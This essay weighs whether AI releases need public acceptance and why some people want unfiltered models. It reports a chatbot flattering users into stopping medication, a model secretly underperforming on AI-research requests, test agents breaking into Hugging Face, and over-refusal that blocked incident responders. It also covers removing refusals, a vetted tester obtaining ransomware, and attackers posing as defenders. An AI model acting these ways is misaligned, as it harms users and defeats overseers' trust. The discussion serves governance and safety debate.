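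One objection is that nobody elected the heads of car companies or newspapers either, and few earlier technologies needed society's acceptance before release. In a market, people show that they accept a product by using it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in total. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026). These people were free not to use the products, and they have tried them, whereas most voters would be judging a model they had not tried.

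The fact that some people use a product doesn't show that others consent to its risks. Of the little over eight billion people in the world, roughly seven billion don't use an OpenAI product in a given week. If a model helps somebody make a dangerous virus, those people face it along with the users.

Users haven't agreed to much. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email accepts, at most, the risk of a bad email, and has formed no view about what a stranger might do with the same model. Some people use AI because their employer requires it or their competitors use it, so it is doubtful how free they are to refuse. People can't use a model until the developer releases it to them, so they can't have authorised that release by using it. Their use could only count in favour of releasing the next model, which will probably be more capable and carry different risks.

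High user numbers are still evidence that people benefit from a system, so they would help a developer to meet Hansson's condition that the people at risk get something out of it. But they don't give the developer the authority that, under this argument, it lacks.

A better objection is that voters have perhaps already left this decision to companies, just as they let companies decide which cars to sell. The legislatures they elected could have required approval for each release, and most have chosen not to. Whether this gives companies authority depends on how we interpret the legislatures' inaction. MacLean (1986), in *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, thought it a deep problem to say what counts as consent when opinions are divided. If Congress debated a licensing rule and rejected it, American developers could fairly claim some authority from the result. They could claim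 less if Congress was deadlocked, and in either case Congress does not represent people in other countries.

The authority argument is therefore strongest against a company that acts where no legislature has considered the question, or whose models endanger people not represented by a legislature that has. How such a company could meet the objection is less clear. Steven Boykey Sidley, who wrote the Daily Maverick column, wants to put AI to a vote but admits, "I have no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper."

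### One mistaken developer is enough

The third argument applies even to developers who care only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. Members judge the step independently and sometimes get it wrong. The member with the highest estimate of its value decides for all of them, and that estimate is likely to be too high. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner did so, thinking that a few would do little harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

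Similarly, in 2019 two graduates published a full-size copy of GPT-2 while OpenAI and some other developers held theirs back. By November, however, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Several developers can each release a dangerous kind of model, and each of them may misjudge it.
2. If each acts on its own judgement, harmful releases will happen more often than if they decide together.
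3. So a developer should not release such a model on its own judgement alone.

Suppose nine developers have each built a similar model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging whether it would do more harm than good. If the model is harmful, the chance that all nine recognise this is 0.9^9, or about 39 per cent. In the other 61 per cent of cases, at least one developer releases it. In general, if N developers each err with probability p, the chance that at least one releases a harmful model is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

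Giving every developer a veto creates the opposite problem. If the model is good and all nine must agree to release it, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one wrongly blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and cite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. A majority vote gives the wrong decision only if five or more developers err together, which happens about 0.09 per cent of the time.

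| Who must agree to a release | Harmful model gets out | Good model is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 61% | One in a billion |
| At least five of the nine | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| All nine | One in a billion | 61% |

The majority does so well because the example assumes that the nine developers err independently, and real developers probably don't. They run similar tests, hire from the same pool of researchers and all earn money from releases. Suppose a flaw in a shared test misleads all nine 5 per cent of the time, and separate mistakes bring each developer's total error rate to the same 10 per cent as before. A majority then errs about 5 per cent of the time, more than fifty times as often as when errors were independent. If any one developer can decide to release a model, a harmful one is released about 42 per cent of the time, so the majority rule is still much better. If the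 nine shared every mistake, all three rules would fail 10 per cent of the time and voting would not help.

A developer might instead correct for the curse in private, by demanding stronger evidence before it acts. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that an agent who allows for its own fallibility will already act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious it should be in a simple model. When two agents can act, each should wait until the estimated benefit is about half the size of a typical error in the estimate. With four agents, the benefit should be as large as a typical error. But they doubt whether people can do this in practice. A developer would have to guess how many others have a similar AI system, and rely on them to be equally careful.

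Another objection is that Galileo defied the Church, and a good deal of progress came from people whose contemporaries wanted them to stop. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, takes a similar view. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas call the Galileo example embarrassing for their case in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of their article. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, that humanity may have been lucky, or that people used to defer so heavily to authority that some extra unilateral action did good. The last explanation seems plausible for seventeenth-century astronomy, but much less so for an industry that rewards companies for being first and where nobody can recall an open-weight model if releasing it turns out to be a mistake.

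If the developers should decide together, they could use one of the norms that Bostrom and colleagues propose, a majority vote among those able to act, which here means the nine companies. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that anyone who thought the technology a bad idea and declined to build it would have no vote, so the electorate would lean towards release. They also worry about helping powerful groups to coordinate. Nine companies voting on which products reach the market would look rather like a cartel. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a case in which two of the three agents able to act favour a step but almost all of the millions it affects oppose it, and they leave open whether those millions should vote.

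The arithmetic can't settle that question in the public's favour. Majorities improve on individuals only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If nine people each misjudge a question 60 per cent of the time, their majority gets it wrong 73 per cent of the time, and adding more such voters makes it worse. Most of the public might do that badly at judging whether a model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A panel of independent specialists would be a better remedy for the curse, at least on questions like that.

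The example also assumes that there is one right answer, which everybody is trying to estimate. That assumption fits the question of whether a model is dangerous, but it fits much less well when people disagree about what they want, such as whether cheap translation is worth the loss of translators' jobs. A translator who votes no has not necessarily made an error that a larger sample would average out. For such questions, the argument for asking the public has to be based on fairness or authority.

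### The cost of a backlash

The argument from prudence appeals to the developer's own interests. Besides legal permission, a company needs customers, neighbours willing to accept its data centres and politicians who won't ban its products. It may lose all of these if people feel that a technology was forced on them. A developer who wants to stay in business therefore has good reason to win public acceptance before release. Writers on business call this informal permission a social licence.

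Kevin Frazier (2026) argues in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, an essay of 15 June, that AI developers need society's acceptance. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, thinks the leading developers' social licence is "already under strain". He cites growing opposition to data centres and widespread doubt that AI will bring broad gains, and expects the threat of mass opposition to increase for as long as developers ignore the question of acceptance. As a remedy, he proposes a council of randomly selected citizens, which would choose among the written "constitutions" that set out how models should behave.

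The prediction is believable, and a company that doubts every moral argument for consulting the public could still act on it. But the motive it gives the company lasts only as long as the threat. If executives concluded that opponents were too few or too badly organised to do any damage, they would have no self-interested reason left to consult anyone, whereas a duty to the people at risk would remain.

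A company that consults the public only to avoid trouble may also focus on the wrong people. Residents near a proposed data centre can fill a planning meeting, and investors will notice. A farmer with no internet connection can't boycott a chatbot or vote out an American senator, so the company can ignore him, however much danger it puts him in.

A company also doesn't have to give up any power to keep its licence. It can consult people and then do what it had already planned, or spend the money on advertising instead. Frazier himself warns of "participation washing", in which public engagement is only token.

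Avoiding a backlash is a stronger motive for a government, which is responsible for public welfare, because a badly received release could lead to a ban that deprives everyone of useful systems. But then the duty comes from that responsibility, and a backlash is just one of the harms the government has to consider. It might decide that the best way to prevent a backlash is a good safety agency, or a share of the profits for people who lose their jobs, and never ask the public to accept a model.

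## Does public approval make a release right?

A developer that has won public approval for a release could conclude that the approval makes the release right, that it is evidence the release is right, or that it gives the developer authority to go ahead even if the release turns out to be a mistake.

Two invented systems help distinguish these claims. The first is a companion chatbot that four in five voters approve of. Most users enjoy it, but it flatters them and agrees with nearly everything they say. Over a few years, it persuades several hundred of them to stop taking medicine they need. The second is a diagnostic model that recognises rare diseases better than any hospital. Sixty per cent of voters reject it because they believe a false rumour that it sells medical records.

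### What approval can do

If public approval made a release right, it would be right to release the companion and wrong to release the diagnostic model, whatever anyone later learned about the medicine or the rumour, which is very hard to believe. A voter deciding whether to approve the companion can't use her own vote as a reason, so she needs reasons about the chatbot itself. On this view, a company could also make its release right just by spending enough on advertising to win approval.

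Elske Bechthold, in a chapter of Smeddinck's *Transdisziplinäre Entsorgungsforschung am Start*, adds that surveys of acceptance measure moods, which scandals, accidents and press coverage can change. If public approval made a release right, a few headlines could make the same release wrong two months later. Bechthold explains an alternative defended by Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment. On this view, a technology is acceptable if there are good enough reasons for people to agree to it, whether or not they have agreed.

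Approval sometimes makes the difference. The main objection to delivery robots on a town's pavements may be that a company is imposing them, and a town vote to allow them largely removes that objection. But the vote can't remove an objection about harm to somebody else. Some ethical theories treat people's actual preferences as a necessary part of any moral judgement. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, points out that such theories have little influence on the ethics of risk, though that doesn't prove them wrong.

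Approval is more plausibly evidence that a release is right than what makes it right. People know things about their own lives that a developer doesn't, so approval from many of them should count for something. How much it counts depends on what they were told. Taebi recounts a case in which a company asked communities in Louisiana to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" that was actually a uranium enrichment plant, and they did. The company had not explained that the plant carried radiological risks or given any figures for the danger, and it had consulted communities some distance away instead of those closest to the proposed sites.

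Even well-informed acceptance can be misleading. If a poor country agrees to store a rich country's nuclear waste, that may mostly show how badly it needs the money. And no one can ask the people who will live near the waste in 500 years.

Something similar to the companion's story already happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how the new version encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI said that the small number of users who tried the update before its launch had seemed to like it. The company withdrew the update about a week later, after users complained online.

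A refusal can be evidence too. Taebi argues that opposition sometimes comes from a real ethical problem that the planners overlooked, such as a local community bearing the risks while a whole region enjoys the benefits. Grunwald (2022), in *Parlamentarische Technikfolgenabschätzung und Risikokommunikation*, therefore objects to attempts to "procure" acceptance, which treat opponents as people to be persuaded. Decision-makers tend to see the opportunities, but the people exposed find these abstract and the risks concrete. So when voters refuse the diagnostic model, somebody should find out why. Once it is clear that they refused because of a false rumour, the 60 per cent figure is almost no evidence of whether the model is any good.

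The claim about authority does better than the others on both test cases. Tax inspectors are entitled to collect a tax even if parliament was foolish to pass it. Likewise, if voters approved the companion under a fair procedure, its opponents could campaign against it but not sabotage its servers. The developer of the diagnostic model would have to respect the refusal while trying to correct the rumour. This is hard on patients who may die undiagnosed in the meantime, but otherwise developers would be free to ignore any vote they disagreed with.

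Having the authority to release a system doesn't give a developer a reason to release it, though. A developer who knew the companion was harming people should hold it back even if the public voted to release it.

Authority also has to come from a decision made under a recognised procedure, so an opinion poll can't confer it. As Bechthold presents Grunwald's approach, when people refuse to accept a decision about a risky technology, society should change how it makes such decisions. German authorities once planned to bury highly radioactive waste at Gorleben. Protesters distrusted the state's and companies' experts and developed their own expertise, and eventually the country had to start a new search for a site, this time comparing candidates by stated criteria. A better procedure still doesn't guarantee a good result. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, a study of three projects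 that turn waste water into drinking water, concludes that even an ideal strategy for public participation can't ensure that a technology is ethically acceptable.

### How actual judgements bear on acceptability

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel uses John Rawls's method of wide reflective equilibrium to explain what role public approval has if it matters but doesn't settle what is right. People start with their judgements about particular cases, their principles, and more general moral theories. Where these conflict, people revise one or another, and they repeat this until everything fits together.

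In Taebi's summary of van de Poel's account, acceptance means that people keep their judgements about cases fixed and adjust their principles and theories to fit them. To find out whether something is acceptable, they must also examine those judgements and perhaps give them up.

In the companion example, most people judge that the company should release the chatbot. Many of them presumably also believe that nobody should sell a product that talks sick people out of treatment. If they keep their judgement, they have to weaken that principle, perhaps by adding that adults may take medical advice from whomever they like. Or they could ask whether they would have approved the chatbot if they had known it talked patients out of taking their medicine, or if one of those patients had been their brother. Many people would probably then change their minds, though others might still approve because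 bookshops are allowed to sell bad medical advice.

This account of how public opinion should matter seems about right. A moral theory that condemned everything people accept would be suspect, but any single opinion is open to criticism, however many people share it.

In his own, slightly different version, Taebi places acceptance at the level of judgements about cases and acceptability at the level of moral theory, and hopes the two will meet in shared principles in between. He argues that ethical analysis has often been done without asking the people at risk, and so lacks an input it needs.

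Neither version would tell a developer what to do, because two groups can each reach a consistent position and still disagree about the companion. Van de Poel replies, and Taebi agrees, that a lack of consensus can itself be a source of debate and reflection. That is reasonable for ethics, but a release decision can't stay open indefinitely, so a society that used this method would still need a procedure for deciding.

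Taebi also suggests asking people to judge a nuclear waste site as if it were planned for their own community, and admits that this might produce very cautious answers. The equivalent here would be to ask voters to imagine that their own child is among the companion's victims. For the test to be fair, they would also need to imagine that their child has the disease that only the diagnostic model can recognise.

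### Outvoted minorities

Most voters won't do this, but their votes still count. A majority may therefore approve a system that seriously harms a few people, or reject one that a few people badly need. In the invented cases, the companion harms hundreds of people while millions use it contentedly, and most of the people who voted down the diagnostic model will never need it.

The majority need not be selfish for this to happen. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, observe that everyone may share an interest, such as freedom from harassment, while a particular threat to it falls mainly on one marginalised group. Other voters may then fail to recognise the threat. In that case, a majority voting for what it believes is everyone's interest would still get the answer wrong.

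One proposed remedy is quadratic voting, which lets people express how strongly they feel. Each voter receives a budget of credits to spread over many questions, and casting n votes on one question uses n² credits. Suppose 30 million people vote on the diagnostic model, and 30,000 of them have a disease it could identify. With 100 credits each, these patients could cast ten votes apiece. If everybody else casts one vote and the split would otherwise be 60 to 40, the patients' 270,000 extra votes would fall far short of the majority's lead of 6 million. Cohen and Suzor also point out that quadratic voting does nothing to restrain a majority that feels strongly about denying equal treatment.

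The usual reply is that rights limit what a vote can authorise. Constitutions protect some rights from majorities for this reason. A right not to suffer grave harm might rule out releasing the companion, however popular it was, or at least require the company to stop it from giving medical advice.

The same reply applies when the public refuses a release, though less clearly. It would be hard to show that a patient has a right to make a developer release anything. But she has a stronger complaint if a public vote stops her doctor from using a working diagnostic model that its developer is willing to supply, because the public is then interfering with her treatment. A court could address that complaint by allowing hospitals to use the model and keeping the ban for everyone else.

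So a fair acceptance requirement would let the public decide only within limits. Somebody has to apply those limits, and rights are easiest to apply when there is an identifiable victim. They help much less with a release that exposes everyone to a tiny risk of death, because philosophers disagree about when imposing a risk infringes a right. Courts also tend to act after the damage is done. Cohen and Suzor want people to be able to challenge decisions about AI outside any vote or consultation. They think this requires groups that can organise, a separation of powers, and information that doesn't come from the company. The companion's victims would need all of these, and without them each victim might think it had happened only to them.

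### Voting before anyone knows

Better information would have changed the vote on the diagnostic model, since the truth about the rumour was available. But the effects of a really new technology are often unknown, even to its developer. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the control dilemma or the Collingridge dilemma. Van de Poel (2015) explains in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change easily.

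The dilemma is a problem for anyone who wants a public vote before release. An early vote could stop a system, but voters would be guessing at its effects. A later vote would be better informed but might come after schools, hospitals and employers had reorganised around it. Van de Poel argues that the information a rational person would need to consent may not exist yet. Experts would be guessing too, though less wildly, so letting them decide wouldn't solve the problem.

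One response is to get better at forecasting. Grunwald thinks analysing consequences in advance has become indispensable. He argues that after Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima, introducing technology by trial and error is neither rational nor ethically defensible. Van de Poel agrees that foresight is worth having but doubts it can remove most surprises. He also warns that forecasters can waste attention on thrilling and unlikely scenarios, such as "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume all the matter on Earth. Eric Drexler, who came up with the idea, later called it unlikely. But an unlikely catastrophe can still be worth a lot of attention if it is big enough.

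Van de Poel prefers a gradual introduction in which people watch for effects and correct mistakes as they appear. The idea draws on Karl Popper, who favoured small social reforms over revolutions because people can learn from small errors, and on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought governments usually have to "muddle through".

### The case for gradual deployment

OpenAI has made a similar case for its own releases. In 2023 Sam Altman argued that releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems would be safer than making one sudden leap. He said this would let people experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, give governments time to write rules, and let society work out what it wanted while the stakes were fairly low. The company's staged release of GPT-2 followed the same logic on a small scale.

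This is a strong answer to Collingridge, because developers can learn from each release before the next one, and no step is large enough to be a disaster. The GPT-4o episode partly supports it, because users found in days what OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company could still reverse the update.

That problem was unusually easy to notice, however, because, as Dai and colleagues point out, it affected all sorts of users and the flattery made for funny or alarming posts. If a model gave bad advice only to people with one uncommon illness, the flaw might never attract attention. Dai and colleagues propose a system in which anyone affected by a model can report a bad experience, and an administrator looks for patterns across the reports. Their precedent is the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, which compares each complaint's frequency with its normal frequency. Such a system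 would make gradual deployment much more informative, though a person harmed by someone else's use of a model may not know that a model was involved.

A more serious objection is that exposure creates dependence, which can make a model hard to withdraw. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, in which posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to increase substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Forum posts can't show how common such use was or what caused the increase. But when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, just over a year after its release, users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

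Public approval means less once people depend on a system. By the time the public votes on whether to keep the companion, many voters will rely on it, partly because the company released it without asking them. Some of their attachment may reflect a real benefit, and dismissing it would be arrogant. But they are no longer choosing between having the system and never having had it, and a developer could win nearly any vote by releasing first and asking a year later.

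Gradual deployment also assumes that the developer can reverse course. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* includes in its definition of an experiment that it should be possible, in principle, to stop if the effects turn out to be undesirable. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop, because nobody can recall the copies. The developer could start with a hosted version and publish the weights only after a year without serious trouble. This would catch flaws that appear in ordinary use, but it wouldn't show what people do after removing the safeguards, which is the main thing that changes when the weights are published.

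### Release as a social experiment

Van de Poel would call every such release an experiment on society, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way, because some of the consequences will become known only afterwards. People can, however, run the experiment more responsibly. A 1983 engineering textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed that such experiments need informed consent, as medical trials do. Van de Poel rejects this, partly because it gives every affected person a veto. He instead derives 16 conditions from four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be just.

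The table applies them to AI. The verdicts assume a careful developer and a cooperative government.

| Van de Poel's condition | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Yes, after thorough testing | Only after a hosted release |
| 2. Monitoring of risks that respects privacy | Yes, with limits on reading users' chats | Hardly at all |
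| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Yes | No |
| 4. Risks contained as far as reasonably possible | Yes | Only by safeguards that users can remove |
| 5. Deliberate scaling up | Yes | Smaller models first, but no control over the number of users |
| 6. Flexibility and no lock-in | Partly, until people depend on it | Partly: users can change supplier, but copies remain |
| 7. No damage to society's resilience | If institutions can still work without it | The same |
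| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Usually | Usually |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Yes, by contract or law | Only until others alter the model |
| 10. The people affected are informed | Partly | Partly |
| 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | Possible | Possible, but copies cross borders |
| 12. The people affected can influence the experiment | Possible | Mostly before release |
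| 13. The people affected can withdraw | Some users | Some users |
| 14. Vulnerable people are protected, left out or given particular benefits | Partly | Hardly at all |
| 15. Hazards and benefits are fairly shared | Only with government help | Only with government help |
| 16. Harm is reversed or compensated | Compensation only, for the worst harms | The same, and it is harder to find who should pay |

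Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, and he expects people to revise the list as they use it. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, which applies his approach to biofuels, adds that people in such an experiment can learn about their own values as well as the technology. For example, someone who saw no harm in the companion might change her mind after watching a friend talk only to it.

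Withdrawal is the hardest condition for a powerful model to meet. A user can close an account, but a hospital patient can't opt out of the risk that criminals will use the model to attack hospitals. An employee also can't easily refuse a system that her firm requires, which is a problem for applying the framework to AI at work, as *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* does. If withdrawal were essential, no release of a dangerous model could meet the conditions. The sensible reading is that the less people can withdraw, the more the developer owes them under the other conditions, especially containment and compensation.

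Public approval is van de Poel's condition 11, which he calls a form of collective consent. He recognises that a majority could use it to sacrifice a few people for the common good, and intends the next five conditions to prevent that. A parliament could meet condition 11 for a hosted model by approving it for one year and studying the incident reports before renewing its approval. If the model's weights were downloadable, the parliament would have to make its only effective decision before any incident reports existed.

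## Why do researchers and hobbyists want unfiltered models?

People who want AI systems that refuse nothing probably have the most to lose from requiring public acceptance, because most voters would be unlikely to approve a powerful model that freely explains explosives. Some are researchers who find that refusals block legitimate work. Others are hobbyists who run models on their own computers and don't think a company or an electorate should decide what those models may write.

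### What "unfiltered" covers

The simplest unfiltered model is a base model, such as GPT-2. It has learned to predict the next piece of text but has not been trained as an assistant. It continues whatever text the user supplies, so it might follow a question with an answer or with more questions. It rarely refuses, because nobody has trained it to.

Other unfiltered models are assistants trained to follow instructions but not to refuse any. Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, published several in 2023, including WizardLM-30B-Uncensored. The rest are ordinary models altered after release. Anyone with the right software can remove the refusals from an open-weight model. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that by May 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed over 6,000 models altered in one popular way, up from about 600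 in 2024.

A model without refusals still reflects the text it learned from and the choices of whoever trained it, so it isn't neutral. One reader asked Hartford how he could recognise bias in a model's answers, and whether he was just replacing it with his own.

### What researchers need

Scientists need to repeat each other's experiments. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that this is difficult with hosted models because companies regularly retire them. A downloaded copy stays the same as long as somebody keeps it. GPT-2's critics made a similar complaint in 2019.

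Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, need its weights. They may also want both the base model and the finished assistant, to see what the later training changed. With a hosted assistant, they often can't tell whether the model declined a question, a separate filter caught it, or the website blocked it.

Most of these needs are for weights or a copy that doesn't change, and a model that still refuses some requests would often meet them. But some work requires a model that will produce unpleasant text. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2022 project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most hosted models would have suppressed.

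Security teams have the most urgent case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team tried to investigate with a leading American model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The complaint is plausible, because an investigator has to show the model malicious code and ask what it does, and an attacker might ask the same thing. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to detect the attack and understand its scope. The episode supports open weights more directly than it supports removing refusals, since Z.ai had released GLM 5.2 for general use.

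Privacy matters to security teams too, because some companies can't send their source code to an outside service and so go without the best hosted models. SRLabs, a security firm, ran a small open model on a Mac laptop to look for flaws in a financial app and a voting app. The model produced about as many findings as leading hosted models, including some they missed, and no code left the laptop. The number of findings doesn't measure their quality. Even with these results, SRLabs concluded that local models work best alongside hosted ones.

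### Protection for outside testers

Researchers also want to test models without depending on the developer's goodwill. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that companies' terms of service forbid much of this work, such as attempts to get past a model's safeguards. They knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

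Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two voluntary commitments:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company promises not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Testers would report a flaw promptly and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. The company would not have sole discretion to decide what counts as good faith.
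- **A technical safe harbour.** The company promises not to suspend testers' accounts for such research, and offers an appeal if it does so by mistake. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve the testers, so that a company couldn't favour its friends.

A malicious user would gain little from the promise, because protection depends on how testers behave, and they may have to justify their conduct in court. It also would not protect anyone from criminal charges, which matters for image generators because some test images could be illegal to create.

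About 350 researchers signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to cover some research on model safety. But none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection, according to a summary by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), three of the researchers made the case to American policymakers. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with ethical hackers, launched a standard set of legal protections that other companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Adoption is voluntary, according to *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026), so companies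 that don't want scrutiny can ignore it.

Safe harbours for outside testers don't conflict with requiring public acceptance, and they could make public decisions better informed. But this proposal covers systems that are already public, so people voting before a release would benefit only if testers had the same protection earlier.

### Vetted access

Companies spent much of 2026 developing a compromise for security work that gives most people a restricted model and approved users a more permissive one. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February. By April, the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they had verified their identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant with fewer restrictions on defensive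 work.

Anthropic had started more narrowly, with hand-picked partners for Mythos, but it also ran a programme that others could apply to. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a larger version in October. Anthropic's generally available models block most security work, because finding a flaw to repair it takes the same skill as finding one to exploit. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page, explains who can get more access. A "red team" here is a group that attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

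| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing tools to exploit flaws | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government helps to review each application |

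Individual applicants must describe their work and show a government photo ID, and may also have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm that lacks a recognised industry credential can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two testers with offensive-security certificates. Anthropic generally keeps users' data to watch for misuse, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

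These rules exclude some capable people. An independent researcher can't get Red Team Access, however good they are. Testers at a foreign electricity company who want the highest tier need approval through a process that involves the US government. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, is quoted by reporters Soni and Singh as wanting powerful unrestricted models for "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)". Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* says that the safeguards misclassify defensive work and switch users to weaker models. The White House also has a "trusted partner" programme for early access, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

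AI researchers have a separate complaint. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its 319-page safety report disclosed that the model would quietly give worse answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Fortune (2026) describes a major backlash within hours. Nathan Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, objects more to the secrecy than to the restriction, because users can't judge a model's answers without knowing whether they were deliberately made worse. Lambert would like academics and non-profit staff to have access without these safeguards, and argues that science can't advance inside a single company because others have to test its ideas.

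A looser programme would help some of these people, but the existing one may already be too loose. In April 2026 Anthropic's safeguards blocked Graham Helton, a security tester. He applied to the programme and got in within a few days. He then asked the model to write ransomware, which his approval expressly excluded, and it complied. Helton compares the programme with the identity checks banks must carry out on customers, and doubts that the vetting was robust (*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, 2026). Anthropic has since added tiers and evidence requirements. Companies have a reason to ask for proof, since Soni and Singh report that attackers have tricked models by posing as defenders.

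### "It's my computer"

Hobbyists have a different complaint. In his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, Hartford accepts that public chatbots should refuse to give instructions for bombs or methamphetamine, but he gives four reasons why people should also be able to have models that don't refuse.

His first reason is cultural variety. He thought popular models reflected American culture and a progressive political outlook because their makers had trained them on ChatGPT's answers. He argues that no single set of values is correct, and that Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans all deserve their own models. His second reason is that refusals prevent legitimate uses. A novelist may need a convincing murderer, adults may want erotic role-play, and someone may ask how a bomb works out of curiosity, without building one. His third reason is ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what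 I want." Finally, he thinks developers need a model without built-in values before they can add whatever values they choose.

The argument from variety is a good objection to requiring a national vote on what every model can say about sex or religion, because minorities would have to live with the majority's taste even when nobody else would be affected. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that the developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable, while people who adapt open models can decide differently. But variety doesn't require a model that never refuses, since a conservative Muslim model and a liberal atheist one could differ on almost everything and still both refuse to help with nerve gas.

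The argument from ownership is weaker than it sounds. Hartford compares a model to a toaster, a car and a knife, which do what their owners want. But many colour copiers are designed not to copy banknotes, and few people think this violates their owners' rights. More importantly, owning a computer gives someone a claim to control the software already on it, but doesn't oblige anybody to supply new software. An acceptance requirement would apply before the hobbyist owned a copy of the model, so Hartford would need another reason why the developer must be free to publish it.

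He ends by arguing that users are responsible for what they do with a model, as they would be with a knife. That works when the police can find the user and the harm is small enough for punishment or damages to be meaningful, but it works less well for an anonymous attacker in another country. The argument also leaves out users who are a danger to themselves. When the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave Hartford a grant, 404 Media ran a critical report and warned in the headline that this kind of AI "will tell you how to kill yourself".

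Privacy is perhaps the least controversial reason for running a model at home. Kapoor and colleagues note that local use matters in healthcare because people don't have to share sensitive data with the developer. Someone with an embarrassing symptom, or a drug habit they want to manage more safely, might prefer a program that keeps no record elsewhere and doesn't answer every question by telling them to see a doctor. The risk is that nobody else will notice a bad answer. A model that never objects may also be the wrong adviser for someone who is ill, as with the flattering chatbot in the previous chapter.

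### Who gets the full model?

The strongest argument from this side is about power. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, made it in response to proposals for licensing AI models. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can't be made incapable of harm.
2. So a rule that requires models to be safe will in practice keep the full model inside a few companies and give everyone else a restricted service.
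3. If AI becomes very powerful, people with the full model will have an enormous advantage over everyone else.
4. Others will therefore steal the model, build their own or seek control of the companies that have it.
5. The technology ends up with the rich and the ruthless, while ordinary people have no comparable means of defence.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, made a similar argument in 2026, telling NPR that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". He also compared AI to a search engine and objected to a very small group of companies deciding what is acceptable.

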